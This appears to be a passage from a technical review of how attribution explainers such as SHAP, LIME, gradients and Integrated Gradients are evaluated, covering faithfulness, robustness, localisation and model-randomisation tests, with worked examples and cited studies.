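They also designed an explainer, Square, that minimises infidelity when random square patches are removed from an image. When they scored explainers with this kind of removal on CIFAR-10 photographs, Square had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for both gradients and Integrated Gradients. They describe this result "as expected", since Square optimises the quantity that the test measures. When they switched to the perturbations that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

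### The charge of circularity

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that tests like these don't measure faithfulness. A perturbation test calculates how important some features are, so it is itself an attribution method. Using it to grade another attribution method only measures how similar the two are.

Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with three explainers on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in output. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives and averages the results. HEDGE replaces the other words with a padding symbol. The researchers scored all three with AOPC, the deletion score described earlier, and varied how they altered the text.

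| Explainer | Delete important words | Replace important words with likely ones | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Higher scores are better, and each explainer scores highest on the test most like its own procedure. Some margins are small, but a researcher could make any of the three come first by choosing the test. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare explainers.

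Manna and Sett (2024) repeat the objection in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* and respond by relying on experts. In their proposed system for chest X-rays, a physician must approve each explanation before the patient sees it. This protects patients from absurd explanations, but a physician can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more generally that anyone can define a "correct" explanation and score others by their distance from it, and that the explanation defined as correct will always score best. The paper recommends asking instead whether an explanation brings a measurable practical benefit.

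Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, accept most of the premises but draw a different conclusion. They show that eight common explainers, including LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple linear model to the complicated one. The explainers differ only in the set of altered inputs they try to fit, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible linear model. Looking for the best explanation is therefore futile until someone names a neighbourhood, and the best explanation is then the one that fits that neighbourhood most closely.

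Their experiment used a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They altered the features that each explainer ranked as least important, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is right. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and two similar explainers did best when they replaced these features with zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added random noise instead.

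On this view, the perturbations specify what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an attribution alone doesn't specify this, because readers can take it as a prediction of changes in the output, a ranking, or a way of selecting a few features. B correctly describes what happens when one feature is missing, but it is a poor description of what happens when several are. If the features were sensors on a machine, an engineer worried about a single failure should prefer B, and one worried about a power cut that disables half of them should prefer A.

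This is a good reply to the charge that the scores are meaningless, but it doesn't justify the usual comparisons. If an explainer scores best under its own perturbations, that shows only that it computed what it was designed to compute. This is still worth checking, because most software estimates attributions from a limited sample and may estimate them badly. But to claim that one explainer is more faithful than another, a researcher needs a reason for choosing the perturbations that doesn't come from either explainer.

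In a small study, Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption. Sixteen people used explanations to guess which half the model had relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, but only 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is no better than chance. The perturbation in this study removed either the left or the right half of the image, so it tested almost exactly what the participants had to work out. The result is therefore stronger evidence for matching the perturbation to the reader's question than for infidelity in general.

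### Size without direction inside a language model

The features in an attribution can also be parts of a model's internal activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents one layer's activity as 32,768 features, few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers on these features to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then used SHAP to attribute the classifiers' predictions to individual features.

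They then boosted 116 of the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. But the sign of a feature's SHAP value did not reliably predict whether boosting the feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero.

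Even the link with size is fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a variant of gradient times input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects.

The SHAP values describe the classifiers, while the effects come from GPT-2, so the two could differ even if SHAP described the classifiers correctly. But the linear classifier's own weights did predict the direction of the effects, with a correlation of 0.41, so information about direction was lost in computing the SHAP values. Xie and Al-Moubayed attribute this loss to averaging SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, and their formula for the linear classifier supports this explanation. A feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied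 by the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and its mean activity in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance.

SHAP values for single sentences reflected direction only weakly. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.09, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values.

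Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. When they added a short phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, about chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to stand out.

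## Robustness: whether similar inputs get similar explanations

Most faithfulness metrics score the explanation of one input at a time. Robustness metrics, often called sensitivity or stability metrics, compare that explanation with the explanations of similar inputs. One reason to want these explanations to match is that people tend to apply an explanation to similar cases. Another is the risk of tampering. Subhash and colleagues cite a warning by Ghorbani and colleagues that someone could make an unnoticeable change to a medical image that moves the heat map away from a malignant tumour without changing the model's diagnosis.

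### Nudging the input

Let φ(x) be the attribution for the input x, and let x′ be any input within a distance r of x. The most common formulas are

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

average sensitivity = E ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = max ( ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ )

The double bars usually stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Low scores are good. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input.

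Suppose x₄ rises from 1 to 1.1 in the small model. The product x₃x₄ rises to 1.1, and A divides it equally, so A becomes (2, 1, 0.55, 0.55), a move of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. B counts the product in full for both features and becomes (2, 1, 1.1, 1.1), a move of 0.141. C and D don't move. The table shows what happens when each feature rises to 1.1 in turn.

| Feature raised to 1.1 | A | B | C | D |
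|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.110 | 0.146 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum divided by change in input | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C and D get perfect robustness scores because they ignore the model. A loses points for correctly crediting x₁ with the 0.2 increase in output when x₁ rises to 1.1. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the best possible maximum-sensitivity score, even though it may be meaningless.

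A scores better than B on the average only because its numbers for x₃ and x₄ are half as large, so a 10% change moves them half as far. Dividing every number in an explanation by 10 would make it ten times as robust by any of these formulas.

A robustness score also depends on the distance measure used to compare explanations. If the attributions for two features change from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), the Euclidean distance is only 0.014, but a metric that compares only the top-ranked feature would count this as a complete change.

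Researchers must also choose the radius, the type of noise and the number of samples. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 20 randomly altered copies of each input, with bounds of 0.01 and 0.05 on the alterations. The average change in explanation over 20 random copies is a fair estimate of the true average, but the largest change among them can only underestimate the true maximum. The gap could be large here, because the datasets had up to 1,776 features and few random copies will come near the direction that changes the explanation most.

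Many neural networks use ReLU units, which make the gradient jump at certain points. As two inputs on either side of a jump move closer together, the local Lipschitz ratio for a gradient explanation grows without limit. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do.

Every altered copy needs its own explanation, which takes a lot of computation for explainers that already run the model many times. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) give this as one reason why *BEExAI*, their software benchmark for explainers, includes six faithfulness metrics but only one for robustness. Their other reason is that robustness is easier to quantify. This is true in some respects, since Klotz and colleagues found robustness metrics more stable than faithfulness metrics on satellite images. But that stability is evidence only of reliability, and C's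 score of 0 is also completely reliable.

### Why an explanation changes

A high sensitivity score may come from the explainer alone. LIME and most software for Shapley values rely on random samples, so they can give different attributions for the same input. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets to measure this variation. For every feature, they estimated the distribution of its 50 attributions. They calculated how far apart the distributions of two features were, from 0 if they coincided to 1 if they did not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if its top k features are all at least a chosen distance apart, so that a reader can trust their order.

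With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. DiCE, which looks for small changes to the input that would alter the prediction, did badly. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, random attributions were at least as stable as DiCE's for 96% of inputs.

A low k can result from features with equal true values as well as from a noisy explainer. In A, x₃ and x₄ have the same true value, so their sampled distributions will overlap however many samples the software takes, and k can't exceed 3. Conti and colleagues show that their distance falls to zero as the true importances of two features approach each other.

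Sampling noise can easily dominate a local Lipschitz estimate. If two runs of the explainer on the same input differ by 0.02, and the metric moves the input by 0.01, the ratio is about 2 even where the model is flat, which equals A's score in the table. A simple control is to run the explainer again on the unchanged input and report that difference next to the sensitivity score.

Explanations can also change sharply because the model's output does. Consider a lender's model that outputs 1 (approve) if income x₁ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline value of 0, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 when x₁ is 0.499 and 1 when x₁ is 0.501, so the Lipschitz ratio is 1/0.002 = 500. This jump is unavoidable because Shapley values add up to the output, which also jumps from 0 to 1. Gradient times input gives 0 at both points because the output is flat on each side of the threshold. It therefore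 looks perfectly robust, even though it gives no credit to the only feature the model uses.

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested maximum and average sensitivity on cases where they thought they knew the right answer. They trained a decision tree, which predicts using a series of thresholds, and calculated its explanations from the tree itself. They expected a correct metric to score these explanations as perfectly robust, and both metrics did, with 0.000. But they overlooked that an exact explanation of a tree should change when the input crosses a threshold that matters. The scores presumably mean that none of the small changes they made to the inputs crossed such a threshold.

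In their other test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the explanations with random noise. Both metrics should have given large scores, indicating poor robustness, but maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They attribute this to how the metrics define the neighbourhood, but the software may be at fault instead. The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so two independent values for the same pixel differ by more than 1 on average. Applying the formulas to fresh noise for each input should therefore give large scores. The result is a better reason to distrust untested implementations than to distrust the formulas.

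A third cause is noise unlike anything in the training data. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the pixels of an image. The network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was at most 0.05, and 85% when it was at most 0.06. With normally distributed noise at a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept the right label, although all of them were numerically close to the original. If the network misclassifies a noisy copy, the basis for its output has probably changed too, and an explainer that produces a different explanation is working properly. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that such tests reveal weaknesses in the network rather than in the explainer.

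The same problem can arise in tabular data. Pereira and colleagues turned each category into columns that contain only 0 or 1. If the software adds noise to these columns, a customer may become 0.97 self-employed and 0.04 retired, values that no customer in the training data has.

### Allowing for changes in the model

Bhatt and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing an input only with real examples from the dataset that lie within the radius and get the same prediction. This excludes unrealistic noisy inputs and pairs on opposite sides of the lender's threshold. But in a dataset with many features, an input may have no neighbours within a small radius. A classifier can also give two inputs the same prediction with very different confidence, such as 0.99 and 0.51.

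Kiourti and colleagues limit both the distance between the inputs and the change in the model's score for the predicted class. They generate neighbours with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. These neighbours are much more sensible than noisy copies, but the method takes a lot of computation because each image tested needs a newly trained pair. In their experiments, they also set the limit on the score change so high that, in practice, only the requirement to keep the same label restricts the score, which makes their condition close to the one Bhatt and colleagues use.

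A model can produce the same output for two similar inputs for different reasons. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁ if x₃ is below 0.5, and x₂ otherwise. At (1, 1, 0.49), the output is 1 and comes entirely from x₁. At (1, 1, 0.51), it is still 1 but comes entirely from x₂. Gradient times input correctly changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a distance of 1.41 for a change of 0.02 in the input. With a baseline of 0, Shapley values change from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), a distance of 0.71. Both explainers therefore look unstable even when only inputs with equal outputs are compared.

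Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, had this kind of case in mind. They trained a small network to separate two classes arranged in circles. When they nudged a point slightly, its predicted class stayed the same, but for some nudges the network's internal activity came to resemble its activity for the other class. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. Their measures, called relative stability, therefore divide the change in the explanation by a change in something else:

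relative stability = max ( ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / change )

The numerator uses the percentage change in each attribution, so the scale of the explanation no longer matters. The denominator can be the percentage change in the input or in the network's internal activity, or it can be the change in the network's output before conversion to a class. A small minimum value prevents division by zero. As before, high scores mean an unstable explanation, and the metric compares only inputs with the same predicted class.

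When x₄ rises to 1.1 in the small model, the values A and B give x₃ and x₄ all change by 10%. The numerator is 0.141 for both explanations, and the input and output each change by 0.1. A and B therefore tie at 1.41 on the input and output versions, which removes B's unfair disadvantage. However, D still gets a perfect 0, and C's score requires dividing zero by zero for three of its four features.

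For the model that switches between x₁ and x₂, the output version gives an even worse robustness score, because the output doesn't change and the denominator falls to its minimum. Only the version based on internal activity could detect the switch, but it requires access to the network's internals, and someone has to decide which layer's activity represents the model's reasoning.

Agarwal and colleagues tried all three versions on data about credit, bail and income, with 100 inputs per dataset and 50 altered copies of each. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the versions based on internal activity and output, by 12.7% on average. We would expect SmoothGrad to be stable because it averages attributions over noisy copies of the input. The important question is whether this averaging makes it less faithful.

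### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing explanations can make them both more robust and more faithful. They smoothed several explainers in the same way as SmoothGrad and tested them on data including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured maximum sensitivity and infidelity, the squared error in the explanation's predictions of how the model's output changes when the input changes. Lower scores are better for both.

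| Explainer and images | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Infidelity before | Infidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients, MNIST | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
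| Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing never made either score worse here, although it improved infidelity only slightly for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and for both explainers on ImageNet.

A model with one feature shows how robustness and faithfulness scores can both improve. Let the output be x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a straight line with tiny ripples. The ripples change the output by at most 0.01, but they make the gradient vary between −9 and 11, and a change in x of about 0.003 is enough to take it from one extreme to the other. The average gradient over many nearby points is close to 1. This average is much more stable, and it is also a far better predictor of the drop in output when x falls from 1 to 0, which is about 1.

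Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under conditions that this example meets. Roughly, the explanation must vary much more than the model does near the input, and its errors at nearby points must tend to cancel out. In the model that switches from x₁ to x₂, the explanation varies because the model does, so the first condition fails. Averaging gradient times input over both sides of the switch gives about (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is robust but wrong on both sides.

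The explanation with the best faithfulness score can be one of the least robust. On ImageNet, the explainer Square, which minimises infidelity for the removal of square patches, had an infidelity of only 0.04 but a sensitivity of 1.33, the highest in the comparison. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a milder conflict. Its procedure for stabilising heat maps, MeTFA, slightly worsened the insertion and deletion scores of two explainers, RISE and ScoreCAM, but greatly improved their scores on metrics that combine faithfulness with robustness. The same paper introduced those metrics, so they are not independent evidence that the stabilised maps are more faithful.

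Some of this conflict disappears if the model's output changes less abruptly between similar inputs. According to Subhash and colleagues, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that robust models produce more robust explanations. Yeh and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust, lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. A developer who gets a poor robustness score may therefore need a better model rather than a better explainer. Someone auditing a model already in use can't change the model, and a smoother explanation could hide the abrupt changes in output that the auditor needs to find.

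*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic about robustness, arguing that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones and that findings which hold across different methods are more trustworthy. This is plausible when the instability comes from sampling noise or ripples, because these have nothing to do with how the model reaches its output. It doesn't hold in general, because several explainers could agree on a smooth average that describes none of the model's decisions. Subhash and colleagues suggest making an explanation as robust as possible without exceeding a set loss of faithfulness. C would exceed that limit, so it would fail regardless of its sensitivity.

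### Stability across training runs

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) makes a stronger claim for a different kind of robustness. Its Robustness score measures how stable the explanations of the same input are when the same kind of network is trained several times from different random starting weights. Maximum sensitivity instead keeps the model fixed and changes the input.

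The study tested seven metrics on eight explainers across two prediction tasks and several network designs, using brain scans from UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The first stage compared the metrics with three kinds of clinical evidence: maps of where brain tissue differs between groups of people, known links between the volumes of brain regions and the outcome, and the judgments of expert radiologists. Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence. The second stage found that the network's design often affected the scores more than it should if they measured explanation quality. The third examined how much computation the metrics needed and how stable they were, and only the Robustness score did well in all three stages.

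This evidence is useful to researchers studying the brain. If networks with different starting weights all highlight the same region, that region probably contains information about the outcome, and the finding is unlikely to be specific to one network. An easily computed score that predicts agreement with radiologists would also save experts a great deal of time.

Stability across training runs is much weaker evidence that explanations are faithful to the model than that they identify features related to the outcome. Suppose that x₁ always equals x₂ in the training data. One training run might produce the model 3x₁ and another 3x₂, which give the same output for every example. For an input of (1, 1), faithful attributions would be (3, 0) for the first model and (0, 3) for the second, so they would change completely between runs. An explainer that gave (1.5, 1.5) both times would be perfectly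 stable and would correctly show that both features are related to the outcome, but it would misdescribe both models. A hospital using the first model would not learn that it depends on x₁ alone.

Agreement with clinicians is evidence of an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. An "explainer" that ignored the network and always displayed a standard map of the brain damage caused by Alzheimer's disease would get a perfect Robustness score and would probably agree well with radiologists. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review of 75 studies, treats biological validity and robustness as separate properties that need separate tests.

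Researchers can test faithfulness more closely with tasks where they know which parts of the input the network must have used. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) did this with UK Biobank scans from 45,760 people. It used prediction targets tied to particular brain regions, confirmed that the predictive signal depended on those regions, and checked whether the explainers highlighted them.

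## Comparing explanations with an annotated region or a randomised model

Researchers usually know less about what a model must have used than they did for the UK Biobank scans, but many image datasets include hand-drawn outlines of the objects, which localisation metrics use as the right answers. Randomisation tests scramble the model and check whether the explanation changes, so they don't need a right answer.

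### Matching a heat map to an outline

The simplest localisation metric is the pointing game. It takes the pixel with the highest attribution and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the outline. An explainer's score is its share of hits over many images. Two other common metrics use more of the heat map:

top-k intersection = (number of the k highest-ranked pixels inside the outline) / k

relevance rank accuracy = (number of the m highest-ranked pixels inside the outline) / m

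The researcher chooses k, while m is the number of pixels inside the outline. A relevance rank accuracy of 1 therefore means every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it.

Suppose the four features of the small model are patches of a photograph, with a road in patches 1 and 2 and a car in patches 3 and 4. Someone who outlines the car will mark patches 3 and 4. A ranks the road patches first, so with k = 2 it scores 0 on all three metrics. The attribution (0, 0, 1, 1) scores 1 on all three, even though removing the car lowers the output only from 4 to 3 and removing the road lowers it from 4 to 1.

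Localisation metrics measure how closely an explanation matches a person's annotation of where the object is. A low score may therefore mean that the model relies on something other than the object, rather than that the explainer is at fault. The same problem arises when someone judges a heat map by eye. A localisation score is more informative if there is separate evidence that the model relies on the object, for example if its predictions stay the same when the background changes.

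Relying on outlines could also lead an expert to reject a correct explanation because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a model may use statistical patterns that people don't yet know about.

Large objects inflate localisation scores. If the object fills the whole image, every pixel is inside the outline and any heat map scores 1. Klotz and colleagues warn that this makes localisation metrics unreliable for satellite images, where one type of land often covers most of the picture. If forest covers 90% of an image, even a random heat map will score 0.9 on average, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the object covers. Some labels also tend to occur together. A model may recognise ships partly by the sea around them, but heat on the sea lowers the score because it falls outside the ship's outline.

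### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building test images for which they know roughly where the evidence must be. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses mosaics, an idea from Arias-Duart and colleagues. Each mosaic combines four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two show the target class, such as tabby cats, and two show other classes, such as sports cars. The original score, called Focus, is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the two photographs of the target class.

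A mosaic works better than an outline for the car and the road, because the whole photograph of the car counts as correct and an explainer isn't penalised for highlighting the road in it. Fresz and colleagues also count negative attributions. A negative value on a photograph of the target class is a false negative, and a negative value on one of the other photographs is a true negative. They can then calculate the usual classifier measures, such as sensitivity and specificity.

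The method assumes that the model can tell the classes apart and that the evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs with that label. One of the datasets pairs Bernese Mountain Dogs with Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs, which look much alike. If a model found evidence for "Bernese" in a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog's coat, a faithful heat map would highlight that coat and score lower. Rao and colleagues solved this by giving the model a separate output for each photograph in the mosaic, so that the other three could not affect it. The location of the evidence is then certain, but only for a model with this design.

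For tabular data, researchers can instead generate labels from known rules. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa generated datasets with 10,000 rows and 48 features. Up to 12 rules determined the labels, and each row came with a record of the rule and features used to label it. Explanations score well if they identify those features, rank them in the right order and leave out the others.

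However, the planted rule describes the data, and the model may not have learned it. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of about 4,000 candidate datasets and kept 11, ranging from the one where the model performed worst to the one where it performed best. On the hardest of these, the model probably learned the rule badly, so an explanation that correctly shows it using the wrong features would get a low score.

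### A feature that helps without being informative

"Important" can be ambiguous even when we know both the rule behind the data and the model's formula. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with two features. Let the label z be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let η be noise that has nothing to do with z, and let

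x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The model x₁ − x₂ gives z exactly. On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Age was the suppressor variable in the blood pressure example.

Suppose the noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. For one input, z is 1 and η is 3, so the features are (4, 3) and the output is 1. The table shows how much credit several methods give each feature.

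| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, baseline 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Rise in average squared error when the feature is set to 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The third row is a deletion test, which assigns x₂ nearly as much importance as x₁. The fourth row is the "pattern" method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models. It is the only one of the four methods that assigns the suppressor zero importance.

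Both answers are reasonable. Suppose x₁ is a microphone recording speech over a background hum, and x₂ is a second microphone that picks up only the hum. If the hum gets louder, both recordings change but the output stays the same. If someone unplugs the second microphone, the hum returns to the output. An engineer who maintains the equipment should therefore treat x₂ as important, but someone looking for the source of the speech should ignore it.

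A suppressor can even have more weight than the informative feature. In a more general version, each feature has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Only x₁ contains the signal. Wilming and colleagues show that the weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

If the correlation is 0.9 and x₁ is twice as noisy as x₂, the ratio is −1.8.

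Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution should be non-zero only if the feature has a statistical association with the outcome. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all fail this condition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) built a synthetic benchmark from the condition, and many popular explainers did poorly on it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) counts credit given to a suppressor, which has no such association, as a false positive.

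Such a benchmark tests what an explanation shows about the data, not its faithfulness, because the model x₁ − x₂ does use x₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses. A developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know that the model uses x₂. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex also needs to know whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove its influence from another feature. None of the attributions in the table can distinguish these two uses without information about how the data arose.

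### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a more basic test that doesn't require a right answer. They noticed that some heat maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using any model. A heat map that shows little more than edges can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

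In a model randomisation test, researchers scramble a network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until the whole network is random. After each step, they generate a new heat map for the same image and compare it with the original. If the explainer depends on what the network learned, the two should differ.

Randomising the coefficients of the small model might turn it into −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄. A changes from (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 3, 0.25, 0.25), and the rank correlation between the two is −0.33. C and D fail the test because they stay the same.

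In the experiments, plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they included the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. The same happens with A, whose rank correlation rises from −0.33 to 0.78 if we ignore the signs. In real images, this is partly because these explainers multiply by the input. The black background of a handwritten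 digit has the value 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues assigned the training labels at random and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses for CT scans produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. The maps from Gradients and GradCAM changed considerably in this test. Those from Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat, but still gave positive values to most of the digit.

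### When an explanation should stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond to it because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the label. Similar heat maps for the two networks would then both be correct.

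They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must use something more specific. In one, they placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the first kind of object, which could be on either side. Heat maps from untrained networks highlighted both photographs. After training, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both explainers highlighted the object that each network was trained to identify.

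These results show that Guided Backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples. But on ordinary photographs, a developer looking at a Guided Backpropagation map might still be unable to tell a working network from a randomised one.

Correct explanations can also stay similar because randomising a network from the top down leaves much of it intact, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, changing the layers above can't make the output depend on it. A faithful explainer should therefore give the lake a low attribution both before and after randomisation.

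Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong after scrambling. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a weakly active group of neurons then contributes more than a strongly active one. If the groups are the same size, one is ten times as active as the other, and the strong group's contribution is positive, that chance is only about 3%.

Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The heat map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

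The order of scrambling can therefore make a large difference. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations between heat maps before and after scrambling for each of six layers. For the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.02 when the scrambling ran from the top down, −0.18 from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was scrambled. The 0.92 might mean that the explainer missed a real change, or that the layer had little effect on the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the outcome depends on the randomisation technique.

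### Rewarding noise, and two repairs

An explainer that returns new random numbers on every run gets an almost perfect score on the original test, because its maps before and after scrambling are unrelated. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, which may be why they score so well.

The weight-scrambling test also disagreed with a deletion test. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, although they do worse on the scrambling test. Deletion scores have their own faults, so this doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is the more faithful explainer, but it is a good reason not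 to rank explainers by how much their maps change when the weights are scrambled. Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling test only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights at all.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages each heat map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. With this change, gradient-based explainers scored worse, and the largest gap between explainers narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

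Their efficient version explains the image only twice, once with the original network and once with all its weights scrambled. It doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. Instead it calculates

efficient score = ( H(scrambled) − H(original) ) / H(original)

H is an entropy, calculated slightly differently from the one that measures complexity. The software sorts the attributions into bins by value and applies the entropy formula to the share of pixels in each bin. A high score means that the values were spread more evenly across the bins after scrambling.

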